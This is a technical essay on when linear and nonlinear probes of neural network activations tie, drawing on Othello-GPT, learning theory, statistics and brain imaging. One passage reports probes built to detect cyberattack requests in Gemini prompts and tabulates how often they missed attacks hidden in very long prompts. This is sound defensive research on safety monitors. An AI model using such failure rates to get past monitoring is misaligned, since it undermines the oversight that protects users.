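A hidden unit reduces the loss by more than its penalty only if its output is sufficiently related to the label. Let M be the largest possible average of label times output for a hidden unit whose incoming weights have length one. If λ is greater than M, the best MLP sets all its hidden units to zero and outputs a constant. M is 0.5 for the label x₁ but only √2/4, or about 0.35, for the product x₁x₂. With λ = 0.4, the MLP can still learn x₁ or x₂, but it can't learn anything about whether they differ. Choosing λ on a linearly readable property and reusing it for other properties can therefore guarantee that the MLP finds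 no nonlinear structure.

### Structure lost before probing

A probe needs an input of fixed size, but texts vary in length. Researchers therefore often use only the last token's activation or average the activations of all tokens. Either choice can discard information that no probe can then recover. Suppose one text has two tokens with z = +2 and z = −2, while another has two tokens with z = 0. Both average to zero, so any probe on the average gives them the same output. An MLP that processes each token before averaging can tell them apart by computing |z|, which averages 2 in the first text and 0 in the second.

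Kramár and colleagues ran into the problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, in which an attack request may be a tiny part of the text.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long, harmless prompts |
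|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probe in the second row is a linear probe trained on averages, but at test time it uses the highest moving average of the token scores instead of the overall average. It missed few long attacks but raised many false alarms. The activations of individual tokens therefore still contained a linearly readable signal, which averaging over the whole prompt had diluted. An MLP applied to the overall average would have received the same diluted signal, so a tie with the linear probe would have revealed little about the tokens' activations.

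No way of combining tokens is best on every dataset. EleutherAI found that averaging across tokens beat using only the last one on one collection of datasets but did worse on another. On the second collection, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though an attention probe can copy a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the last token. Like MLPs, attention probes can fall short of a simpler probe that they could copy.

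When *Latent Undertow* (2026) added typing errors to the input, giving the probe more tokens helped but making it nonlinear didn't. The score was the share of positive cases detected when the probe raised false alarms on 1% of negative ones. With only the token that ends the user's turn, localized errors lowered the linear probe's score by 12.0 points and the MLP's by 12.5. An attention probe that used all the tokens lost only 0.5 points.

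### Equal scores on familiar data, different scores elsewhere

Hewitt and Liang's tied probes on ELMo had learned different functions, and such differences can matter more on data unlike the training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were reliable. A probe scores 1 for ranking the answers perfectly and 0 for ranking them randomly. On short answers by Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP on middle-layer activations and a small transformer on the model's attention patterns both scored 0.63 on data like their training data. The MLP fell to 0.46 and the transformer to 0.17 when they were trained on several other datasets, and to 0.32 and 0.08 when they were trained on a single dataset from a different task.

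These two probes differed in both inputs and architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. It does show that a tie on familiar data is weak evidence that two probes rely on the same structure. Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes could do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The information was still in the activations, but it was encoded differently in different datasets. A finding that a property is linearly readable therefore applies to the data tested, and the same direction may not work on other data.

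*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones across models, but led to the same conclusions about which model did better and how accuracy changed from layer to layer. This supports using linear probes to compare models, but not concluding that the models represent viewpoint linearly, since the nonlinear probes were more accurate.

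### Othello and the choice of label

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

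They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The MLP's advantage was small on the random network and very large on the trained one, so the MLP was not simply computing the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues also changed activations until the MLP probe decoded a different disc on one square, and the model's predictions changed to match the new board. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

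Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the best accuracies at any layer in their comparison:

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
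| Black, white, empty | MLP | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The paper reports no MLP results for the new labels, but an MLP could have gained at most 0.4 points. Changing the labels had removed the large nonlinear advantage, even though the network and its activations stayed the same.

A disc's color is the XOR of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player, so a linear probe may be able to read both of these but not the color. The linear probe's 75% accuracy fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

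The population gap also depends on which positions researchers include. If they probed only positions where Black is about to move, "mine" would always mean black, and a linear probe could read color almost perfectly. The gap is therefore a property of the activations, the label and the inputs together, not of the network alone. It can also depend on the layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that in deeper Othello models, linear encoding of the board generally increased from layer to layer.

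Nanda and colleagues tested their account by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations to change one square. They then counted the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it missed, judged by the altered board. When the change was a flipped disc, the model averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it, about the same as the 0.12 that Li and colleagues had achieved with their MLP probe. The earlier intervention had worked because the MLP had found a real representation, even though the labels made that representation look nonlinear.

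For numerical properties, the choice of label can be more arbitrary. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron that outputs the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly. They suggest that squared distance may be the more natural label, since the law of gravity uses it.

Li and colleagues' MLP undid the inconvenient coding, but it would have failed on a harder one. Suppose activations store a person's year of death along one direction, and the label is whether the year is odd or even. Over 100 consecutive years, the label changes 99 times. Each hidden unit adds one bend to the MLP's output, and each straight piece can cross zero only once, so the MLP needs at least 98 hidden units. An MLP with 50 would do poorly, and so would a linear probe, even though a linear probe could read the year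 itself perfectly. Researchers should therefore try other codings of the label before concluding that two low, equal scores mean the information is absent.

### Positive controls

As a positive control, researchers can add nonlinear structure to the data and check whether the MLP finds it. If it doesn't, its failure to beat a linear probe on the real label is little evidence that the real label lacks such structure. The most informative version keeps the real activations and replaces only the label with a nonlinear function of them, so that the number of examples, the dimensions and the correlations between entries stay the same.

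For a numerical property, researchers can build a label with a known population gap:

y = √a · s + √g · r + √(1 − a − g) · ε

Here s is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, ε is random noise, and both have a variance of one. The variable r is the product of two other weighted sums, minus the part that a linear function of the activations could predict, rescaled to a variance of one. The best linear probe then has an R² of a and the best nonlinear probe has an R² of a + g, so the population gap is g.

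The test then has four steps:

1. Set a to the linear probe's R² on the real label, so that the planted label is about equally predictable.
2. Train both probes exactly as on the real label, with the same split, tuning and number of runs.
3. Repeat this for several values of g, such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, with new noise and new weighted sums each time.
4. Report the smallest g at which the MLP reliably beats the linear probe, for example in 90% of runs.

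This would help interpret Gurnee and Tegmark's results for New York City, where the MLP scored below the linear probe. If their MLP could reliably detect a planted gap of 0.02, its lower score would be good evidence against a real gap of that size and kind. If it missed even a gap of 0.10, the comparison would be almost uninformative.

For a yes/no property, researchers can set the label to the XOR of two features and flip a known share of the labels to weaken the effect. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* ran a similar test without the flipping. It gave two Pythia models sentences stating whether A, B and C were true, used linear probes to score each statement, and trained polynomial probes on the three scores. When the label was whether an odd number of the statements were true, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.48 and quadratic probes at most 0.68. Cubic probes reached at least 0.999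 at every layer tested. The method recovered the correct degree from real activations, but the conditions were easy because the linear probes identified each statement perfectly and the polynomial probes had only three inputs. The result doesn't show how weak an effect the same probes could find among thousands of noisy entries.

Sometimes another layer of the same network serves as a positive control. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* probed a forecasting network for properties such as volatility. At the embedding layer, which only applies a linear map to the input, MLP probes were already near their best performance, while linear probes improved at a later layer. As in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, the MLPs' success at one layer would make a tie with linear probes at a later layer more convincing.

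A positive control tests only the kind of structure that researchers plant. An MLP may find the product of two features that account for much of the variation in the activations, yet miss the product of two weak ones. It may also find products but miss a label that alternates many times along a curve. Researchers should therefore plant several kinds of structure, including magnitudes and products of weak features, and report the smallest detectable effect for each.

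## Too few examples

An MLP probe and a linear probe can also tie because there is too little data. The MLP may need far more training examples than the linear probe, and a small test set may hide a real difference between them.

### Parameters and perfect fits

With d = 4,096, the common probes differ in size by a factor of up to two thousand:

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
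| MLP, 256 hidden units | 1,049,089 |
| Full quadratic | 8,394,753 |

Nearly all the parameters of the full quadratic probe are weights on its 8,390,656 second-order terms, which are the square of each entry and the product of each pair of different entries.

Even the linear probe is large enough to fit many datasets perfectly. Thomas Cover worked out exactly when in 1965. Take n activations with d entries each, and suppose that they don't line up by coincidence. There are 2ⁿ ways to give them yes/no labels. Cover's theorem gives the number of these labelings that a plane can split without error:

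2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

Here C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. For d = 4,096, the share of labelings that a linear probe can fit falls very suddenly:

| Training examples | Share of labelings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |

If the number of training examples, n, is below the number of activation entries, d, a linear rule can fit any set of labels. With 1,000 training examples and 4,096 entries, a linear probe can fit even the XOR of two entries through accidental patterns in the other 4,094, though it will do no better than chance on new examples. An MLP can fit the training data through the same patterns, so zero training loss doesn't indicate that it has found the product of the right two entries.

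Datasets of this size are common. Acs and colleagues trained their grammar probes on 2,000 sentences, using activations with 768 entries. A linear probe on activations of that size can fit half of all possible labelings of 1,538 examples, which is not far below 2,000.

### How many examples a product takes

Theorists understand the need for data best in kernel methods, which predict a label from an activation's similarity to each training example:

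f(h) = a₁k(h, h₁) + … + aₙk(h, hₙ)

The similarity k might be a curved function g of h·h′/d, which makes the prediction a nonlinear function of h. Kernel methods are relevant to MLP probes because a very wide MLP behaves like a kernel method if its weights barely move from their random starting values. Its similarity function is called the neural tangent kernel.

El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, showed that the curvature of g almost stops mattering when n is proportional to d. If two random activations have 4,096 independent entries with variance one, h·h′/d is typically around 1/64. Near zero,

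g(t) ≈ g(0) + g′(0)t + ½g″(0)t²

and t² is only around 1/4,096. El Karoui proved that, as n and d grow together, the squared terms for all pairs of examples act like a single constant. What remains is linear in h·h′. Each example's similarity to itself is much larger, but this only adds a constant to the diagonal of the similarity table, which works like a larger ridge penalty. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) extends the approximation to kernels that also depend on the length of each vector.

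In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out how many examples a kernel method needs to outperform a linear predictor. They assumed that the activations are spread evenly over a sphere and that the kernel k depends only on the angle between two activations. When the number of examples n is well above d but well below d², a kernel method does no better than the best linear predictor. It needs about d² examples to learn quadratic structure and about d³ to learn cubic structure, so the error falls in steps with long flat stretches between them. At d = 4,096, learning quadratic structure takes about 16.8 million examples. Gurnee and Tegmark's largest dataset had 39,585 places, which is less than ten times d and less than a four-hundredth of d².

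An MLP can do much better if training moves its weights, because its hidden units can turn toward the few directions that matter. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares such an MLP with the neural tangent kernel on a version of XOR with d − 2 random entries added to the input. The kernel needs on the order of d² examples. The MLP with the lowest possible regularized loss on n training examples has an error rate of at most a constant times √(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. Training may not find that MLP. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent does, but their proof covers only infinitely wide networks.

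Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, obtained a similar figure for ordinary training of an MLP of finite width. Each input has d independent entries of ±1, and the label is the XOR of two of them, x₁ and x₂. The MLP needs about d times some power of log d examples to learn it. While the weights are small, the hidden units develop almost independently, and in some of them the component of the weights along x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ grows exponentially. These units come to dominate the output, which makes them grow even faster.

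Glasgow's theorem is encouraging for MLP probes but doesn't guarantee much about any particular probe. It assumes noiseless labels and new examples at every training step, whereas researchers usually make many passes over one small dataset. It also holds only when d is "large enough", and it doesn't specify the power of log d. If the power were two, 4,096 examples would become about 283,000. More complicated rules also need more data. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) trains a network on the parity of k entries with about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, again times a power of log d, so three entries would take about d² examples times that factor.

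These are the orders of magnitude, without constants or logarithms:

| Structure and method | Examples | d = 4,096 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d | 4,096 | 100 |
| Product of two entries, trained MLP | d | 4,096 | 100 |
| Product of two entries, kernel method | d² | 16.8 million | 10,000 |
| Product of three entries, trained network | d² | 16.8 million | 10,000 |
| Product of three entries, kernel method | d³ | 69 billion | 1 million |

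### The effective dimension of activations

The last column matters because activations with 4,096 entries may vary mostly along far fewer directions. El Karoui's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the variance in any direction does not grow with d. El Karoui also warned that random vectors like those in the proof are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, which real data may not be. A follow-up paper, *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010), notes that the earlier assumptions implied truly high-dimensional data, and studies cases between that and low-dimensional data.

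In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020), the activations have d₀ strong directions, each with r² times the variance of the others, and the label depends only on the strong ones. The number that sets the kernel method's need for data is then no longer d but the effective dimension

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

With d = 4,096, 50 strong directions and a variance ratio of 100, the effective dimension is 50, and learning quadratic structure takes on the order of 2,500 examples. With a ratio of 10, the effective dimension is about 410, and the number of examples rises to around 168,000. Ghorbani and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with 1,024 entries and 16 strong directions. When they plotted the kernel method's test error against log n / log d_eff, the curves for different variance ratios nearly coincided. The error of trained MLPs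 also rose with the effective dimension, but more slowly.

This helps only if the label depends on the high-variance directions. If the label depends on the product of the components along two low-variance directions, it doesn't help that most of the variance lies in 50 others.

Measurements of how many directions real activations vary along differ widely. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a Llama and a Qwen model, the variation drops to nearly zero after 50 to 140 directions. But it used only 200 prompts, and *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out that N examples can vary along at most N − 1 directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million activations of each type and found an effective rank of about 90% of d in the residual stream, where most researchers probe,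 and about 60% in attention layer outputs.

The choice of dimensionality measure matters as much as the number of examples. Wang and colleagues' effective rank depends on the standard deviation along each direction, while other measures depend on the variance, which gives more weight to the directions with the largest spread. Suppose 10 of 4,096 directions have a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1. Those 10 directions account for 96% of the variance, but the effective rank is about 2,060.

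Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in real models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions account for 95% of the variance. The same layers contain a few entries with very large values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Probes still predicted inflection accurately in these layers, so the low variance of the remaining directions doesn't mean they carry no information. Rescaling every entry to the same variance before probing makes these low-variance directions easier to use, but also raises the effective dimension.

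### A label that is part linear and part product

A worked example shows how a large population gap can disappear at a realistic dataset size. Let the activations have 100 independent entries with variance one, let u, v and w be three of them, and let the label be

y = √0.5 · u + √0.2 · vw + √0.3 · ε

where ε is noise with variance one. The best linear probe has an R² of 0.5, the best nonlinear probe has an R² of 0.7, and the population gap is 0.2.

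Now fit each probe by least squares without a penalty. With p parameters and n examples, its R² on new data is roughly

R² ≈ 1 − s × n / (n − p)

where s is the share of variance that the best probe in the family leaves unexplained. The linear probe has p = 101 and s = 0.5. The full quadratic has p = 5,151 and s = 0.3. The last column is for a linear probe that also receives the product vw, so that p = 102 and s = 0.3.

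| Examples | Linear | Full quadratic | Linear plus vw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | no unique fit | 0.67 |
| 6,000 | 0.49 | −1.12 | 0.69 |
| 12,700 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The linear and quadratic probes tie with 12,700 examples, although the quadratic probe could explain another fifth of the variance with enough examples. If the activation vectors had 4,096 entries instead of 100, the probes would tie at about 21 million examples.

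With 6,000 examples, a well-chosen penalty on the second-order terms would keep the quadratic probe from scoring far below the linear one, but it would do this by shrinking those terms toward zero. The two probes would then score about the same, even though the quadratic probe might not have found any of the nonlinear structure.

The last column shows that the product is easy to use once it is identified. A probe given the right two entries to multiply needs only one more parameter and gains nearly the full 0.2 with 1,000 examples. The other probes need the extra data to find the right product among 5,050 second-order terms. An MLP also has to find it, though Glasgow's result suggests that it can do so much more efficiently than a full quadratic.

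### Differences too small for the test set

Suppose that an MLP really has learned something that the linear probe has not. The test set still has to be large enough to reveal it. McNemar's test is a standard check for two probes scored on the same items. It ignores the items that both probes get right or both get wrong. If the MLP alone is right on b items and the linear probe alone is right on c, the statistic is

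(b − c)² / (b + c)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Here are the results for two test sets on which the probes succeed and fail at exactly the same rates:

| | 1,000 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Only the MLP right | 30 | 60 |
| Only the linear probe right | 20 | 40 |
| MLP's lead in accuracy | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| McNemar statistic | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 95% interval for the lead | −0.4 to 2.4 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
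| 90% interval for the lead | −0.2 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 |

The lead is significant on 2,000 items but not on 1,000. With 1,000 items, the data are compatible with a lead of more than 2 points as well as with no lead, so a researcher who reported that the probes perform equally well could be wrong.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. If the MLP's true lead is 1 point and the probes disagree on 5% of items, as in the table, McNemar's test has a power of about 29% on 1,000 items and 52% on 2,000. It needs about 3,900 items to reach the customary 80%. Researchers who test on 1,000 items should therefore usually expect a nonsignificant result, even if the MLP really is 1 point better.

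To show that two probes are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, they choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They can claim equivalence if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a margin of 2 points, the smaller test set in the table does not establish equivalence, because its interval reaches 2.2. The larger one does, although the difference there is also statistically significant. Both results can hold because a real difference can be too small to matter.

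The margin should depend on the claim and on how much room is left for improvement. A two-point gain may be negligible when a linear probe is 70% accurate, but at 97% it would remove two thirds of the errors. Only the upper end of the interval matters for concluding that a property is linearly readable, because an MLP that does worse than the linear probe is no evidence of nonlinear structure. An equivalence test compares only the two trained probes. If the MLP had too few training examples, even a million test items would show only that it had not learned more than the linear probe.

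### Planning the size of a probing dataset

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to choose the dataset size before collecting all the data. Researchers run both probes on a small pilot dataset and take half the difference between their scores. They then use a formula from learning theory to find how many training examples would keep each probe's error from chance variation below that amount. To check the recommendation, Zhu and colleagues estimate power by simulation, repeatedly drawing part of the test data, applying McNemar's test, and counting how often it is significant. (Their printed version of the statistic uses proportions, so it has to be multiplied by the number of items.)

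The formula greatly underestimates the number of examples needed because it miscounts the possible probes. For a linear probe with D + 1 weights, each stored in 32 bits, Zhu and colleagues count 2³² × (D + 1) probes. But each weight can take any of 2³² values independently, so there are (2³²)^(D+1). For D = 4,096, they calculate that 40,000 examples guarantee an error below 0.05, but the correct count gives about 73 million. For their other case, with 65,536 examples, the corrected limit on the error is 1.67, which is useless because accuracy can't exceed 1. The miscount also greatly understates how much more data larger probes need. With the correct count, the required number of examples grows almost in proportion to the number of weights, so the small MLP they tested would need about 20 times as many as their logistic regression.

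The corrected formula is too pessimistic to be a practical guide, since linear probes often do well with a few thousand examples. The study's power simulations are more useful and don't depend on the formula. In one, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to word vectors and checked how many test items they needed to detect the drop in the performance of a tense probe. They found that 1,024 items were enough when the noise variance was 0.1, but that they needed up to 16,384 when it was 0.03.

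They also compared logistic regression with an MLP of 20 hidden units on activations from BERT. When the probes had to sort sentences into six classes by length, the MLP did better:

| Test items | Average difference in accuracy | Enough power? |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 4.9 points | no |
| 768 | 3.0 points | no |
| 3,072 | 2.9 points | yes |
| 12,288 | 2.5 points | yes |

A researcher with 768 test sentences would probably have found no significant difference between the linear and nonlinear probes and might have concluded that BERT encodes sentence length linearly, while results from four times as many sentences would have supported the opposite conclusion.

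On another task, the probes had to detect whether two neighboring words had been swapped. Even 16,384 test items did not give enough power, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the comparison "collapses", meaning that the two setups are effectively the same. They treated a nonsignificant difference as no difference. The lack of significance is also puzzling, because the average difference with that many items was 1.3 points. Even if the probes disagreed on a fifth of the items, McNemar's statistic would be about 14. A few badly trained probes may have produced most of the average difference, since Zhu and colleagues report such an outlier in another experiment. An interval for the difference, with separate results for each training run, would have settled the matter.

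### Learning curves

A tie at one dataset size shows only how the two probes compare at that size. To plot each probe's performance against dataset size, researchers can train both on random subsets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 examples and so on, retune each probe at every size, and score them all on the same large test set. Researchers have drawn such curves for handwritten digits and brain scans, and the online description length is the sum of a probe's losses along its curve.

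If the linear probe has leveled off while the MLP is still improving, the tie is probably temporary. In the worked example above, a researcher who found the two probes tied at 12,700 examples could have seen that the quadratic probe was still improving by also training on 8,000, where its R² is only 0.16. If both probes are still improving, the comparison is undecided. Two flat learning curves at the same height are the best evidence that more data would not separate the probes.

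A learning curve can be flat even when more data would help, because of the staircase that Ghorbani and colleagues described. At d = 4,096 and with no strong directions, a kernel method could show almost no improvement between 16,000 and several million examples, and then begin to learn the quadratic part. A researcher could double the dataset five times within that range and see almost no change. Trained MLPs should need far fewer examples to reach the next step, but no theorem gives the number for a particular probe on real activations.

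Noise in the scores can also make a rising curve look flat. If the two probes disagree on 5% of 2,000 test items, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 0.5 points. If the MLP gained 0.3 points on the linear probe with each doubling of the training set, no single gain would be distinguishable from noise, although five doublings would add up to 1.5 points. Averaging over several random training subsets reduces the noise from training, but not the noise from a small test set.

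Researchers can use a positive control to judge how far to trust a flat curve. If the MLP starts to detect a planted product at 5,000 examples, but its curve for the real label stays level with the linear probe's up to 40,000, that is good evidence against a product of similar strength in the real label.

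## Noise and averaging: the evidence from brain imaging

Neuroscientists have compared linear and nonlinear models on thousands of brain scans and often found that they perform about equally well. Researchers disagreed about why, so they ran experiments on noise and averaging, both of which can make a nonlinear relation look linear. They also found that the result depends a lot on how they prepare the data.

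### A tie on UK Biobank scans

In *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (2020), Schulz, Yeo and colleagues used scans of 9,300 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They compared linear classifiers, kernel methods and deep networks on sorting people into ten groups by sex and age, with five age bands for each sex. They trained the models on between 100 and 8,000 people.

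With 8,000 people and 164 measurements of brain structure, the best kernel model was 37.58% accurate and linear discriminant analysis, a linear classifier, was 38.26% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. (Schulz and colleagues call linear discriminant analysis their worst linear model, but the gains they list for logistic regression imply that it scored lower, at about 36.8%.) Deep networks did no better. On single slices through the brain, logistic regression scored 36.1 to 37.6% and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, scored 34.7 to 36.5%. Linear and nonlinear models also performed about equally on functional scans, which track blood flow as a sign of brain activity, and when predicting intelligence-test scores, income and household size.

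On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the same kinds of linear and kernel models were indistinguishable up to about 1,000 training images, but the kernel models were more accurate with larger training sets. With 8,000 images, the worst kernel model was 4.0 points more accurate than the best linear one, and a convolutional network reached 98.6%. On photographs of clothing, the kernel models did not pull ahead until about 4,000 images.

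On the brain scans, the linear and nonlinear models were still improving together at 8,000 people, so a performance gap might appear there too with a larger dataset. Schulz and colleagues confirmed that their convolutional networks could beat simpler models on images of cancerous tissue. This positive control shows that the networks worked, but not that they could have found a weak nonlinear effect in noisy brain scans.

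### Why noise straightens a decision boundary

Schulz and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the tie by adding noise to the digits. They reduced each image to its eight leading principal components, the weighted sums of pixels that capture the most variance, and added Gaussian noise to each component. As they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 5.0, the kernel models' advantage shrank until it disappeared. The learning curves also stopped leveling off, and at the highest noise level they resembled those for brain scans.

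In a second example, noise straightens the best possible boundary between two classes of points in a plane. The first class forms two round clusters and the second forms three, all with the same standard deviation σ. When σ is small, the best boundary is U-shaped. Once σ exceeds about 2, it is practically a straight line.

The formula for the boundary explains why. Let r be the average position of the first class's cluster centers and g that of the second's. When σ is large compared with the distances between the centers, the log odds that a point x belongs to the first class are approximately

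constant + (r − g)·x / σ² + (curved terms) / σ⁴

At a given point, doubling σ divides the linear term by 4 and the curved terms by 16. The points also spread out as σ grows, which slows the straightening but doesn't stop it.

The linear term disappears if the two classes have the same average position, as in the XOR example, where a probe must tell whether two features differ. The best boundary then stays curved or bent at every noise level. A linear probe remains at chance, and noise lowers the nonlinear probe's score toward chance.

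Noise also shrinks the population gap for numerical properties. Take the earlier label that is part linear and part product:

y = √0.5 · u + √0.2 · vw + √0.3 · ε

Suppose u, v and w are independent and normally distributed, and the researcher measures each with independent, normally distributed noise. Let ρ be the share of each measured entry's variance that is signal. The linear part of the label depends on one noisy entry, so its contribution to R² falls from 0.5 to 0.5ρ. The product depends on two noisy entries, so its contribution falls from 0.2 to 0.2ρ².

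| Noise variance / signal variance | ρ | Best linear R² | Best nonlinear R² | Population gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the linear model's R² has fallen to a fifth of its original value, but the population gap has fallen to a twenty-fifth. More examples can't restore the gap, because even the best possible model for the noisy data is nearly linear. We would need cleaner measurements to see how much the product matters.

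The digit experiment doesn't show which problem the kernel models had. At the highest noise level, the best boundary may have been practically straight, or it may have kept a slight curve that 8,000 images were too few to reveal. The experiment also shows only that noise could have caused the tie on brain scans, not that it did. Schulz and colleagues also suggest that the scans may contain little useful nonlinear structure, or nonlinear structure that their models were poorly suited to find. They write that they can't tell which explanation matters most.

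### Raw images and prepared features

Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, objected that most of these comparisons had put deep networks at a disadvantage. The networks had received single slices of the scans or measurements extracted by other software, although their main strength is learning features from raw images.

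Abrol and colleagues used the same ten groups and scans of 12,314 UK Biobank participants. Their convolutional networks received whole three-dimensional maps of gray matter, with about 2.1 million points each. The linear and kernel models received 784 features computed from the same maps. With 10,000 training subjects, the networks reached 58.2% accuracy and the best simpler model reached 51.2%. With 100 training subjects, their accuracy did not differ substantially.

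The models in this comparison had different inputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity. Reducing the maps to 784 features may have discarded information that even a linear model could have used. When Abrol and colleagues trained the simpler models on features taken from inside one of the networks, those models did about as well as the network itself. The network had computed those features from the images through nonlinear steps, but a linear model was enough to read the answer from them. Similarly, a tie between linear and nonlinear probes at a late layer of a language model doesn't show how much nonlinear computation came before that layer.

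The choice of inputs can also make nonlinear structure look much more important than it is. Peng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, built a convolutional network with only 3 million parameters and trained it on whole scans. They compared it with an elastic net, a penalized linear model, which predicted sex from precomputed measurements of brain regions. The three studies report these accuracies for predicting sex:

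| Study | Training subjects | Input to the simpler model | Simpler model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 9,841 | Measurements of brain regions | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Schulz and colleagues | 8,000 | 1,024 principal components | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Abrol and colleagues | 10,000 | 784 random projections | 97.5% | 98.3% |

All three simpler models in the table are linear. A linear model on 1,024 components reached 98.0%, so much of the 11-point gap in the first row probably came from the inputs rather than from sex being strongly nonlinear in brain scans. The comparison is rough because the studies prepared their scans differently. Peng and colleagues scaled all heads to a common size, which removes head size as an easy clue to a person's sex.

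The deep network led by about 0.9 points in both of the other studies. Schulz and colleagues, whose confidence intervals overlapped, wrote that the result didn't change their overall picture. Abrol and colleagues reported a highly significant improvement, but their p-value overstates the certainty because they treated 20 random splits of the same people as independent. Still, the deep network made 46% fewer errors than the linear model in one study and 35% fewer in the other, so if the lead is real, it is hard to call the result a tie.

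One reported tie in predicting age was a mistake. Schulz and colleagues reported an R² of 0.61 for both a linear model and the network from Peng and colleagues. Abrol and colleagues found that the code had swapped the true and predicted ages when scoring the network. This made the R² too low, because the code divided the squared error by the variance of the predictions, which is smaller than the variance of the true ages. If the predictions were well calibrated, a true R² of r would have appeared as 2 − 1/r, so the reported 0.61 would correspond to about 0.72. The swap didn't affect the accuracies for predicting sex.

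Inputs don't explain all of the deep networks' advantage in predicting age. Peng and colleagues also gave their elastic net up to 5,000 principal components of the whole images, and the network still predicted age better at every training size from 50 people up. But the network's accuracy depended heavily on how it was trained. With 2,072 people, its average error was 2.82 years when they used dropout and randomly shifted and mirrored the training images, but 3.67 years without these steps. They cite an earlier linear regression with an error of 3.5 years on 2,679 people, so without these steps the network would have seemed no better than a linear model.

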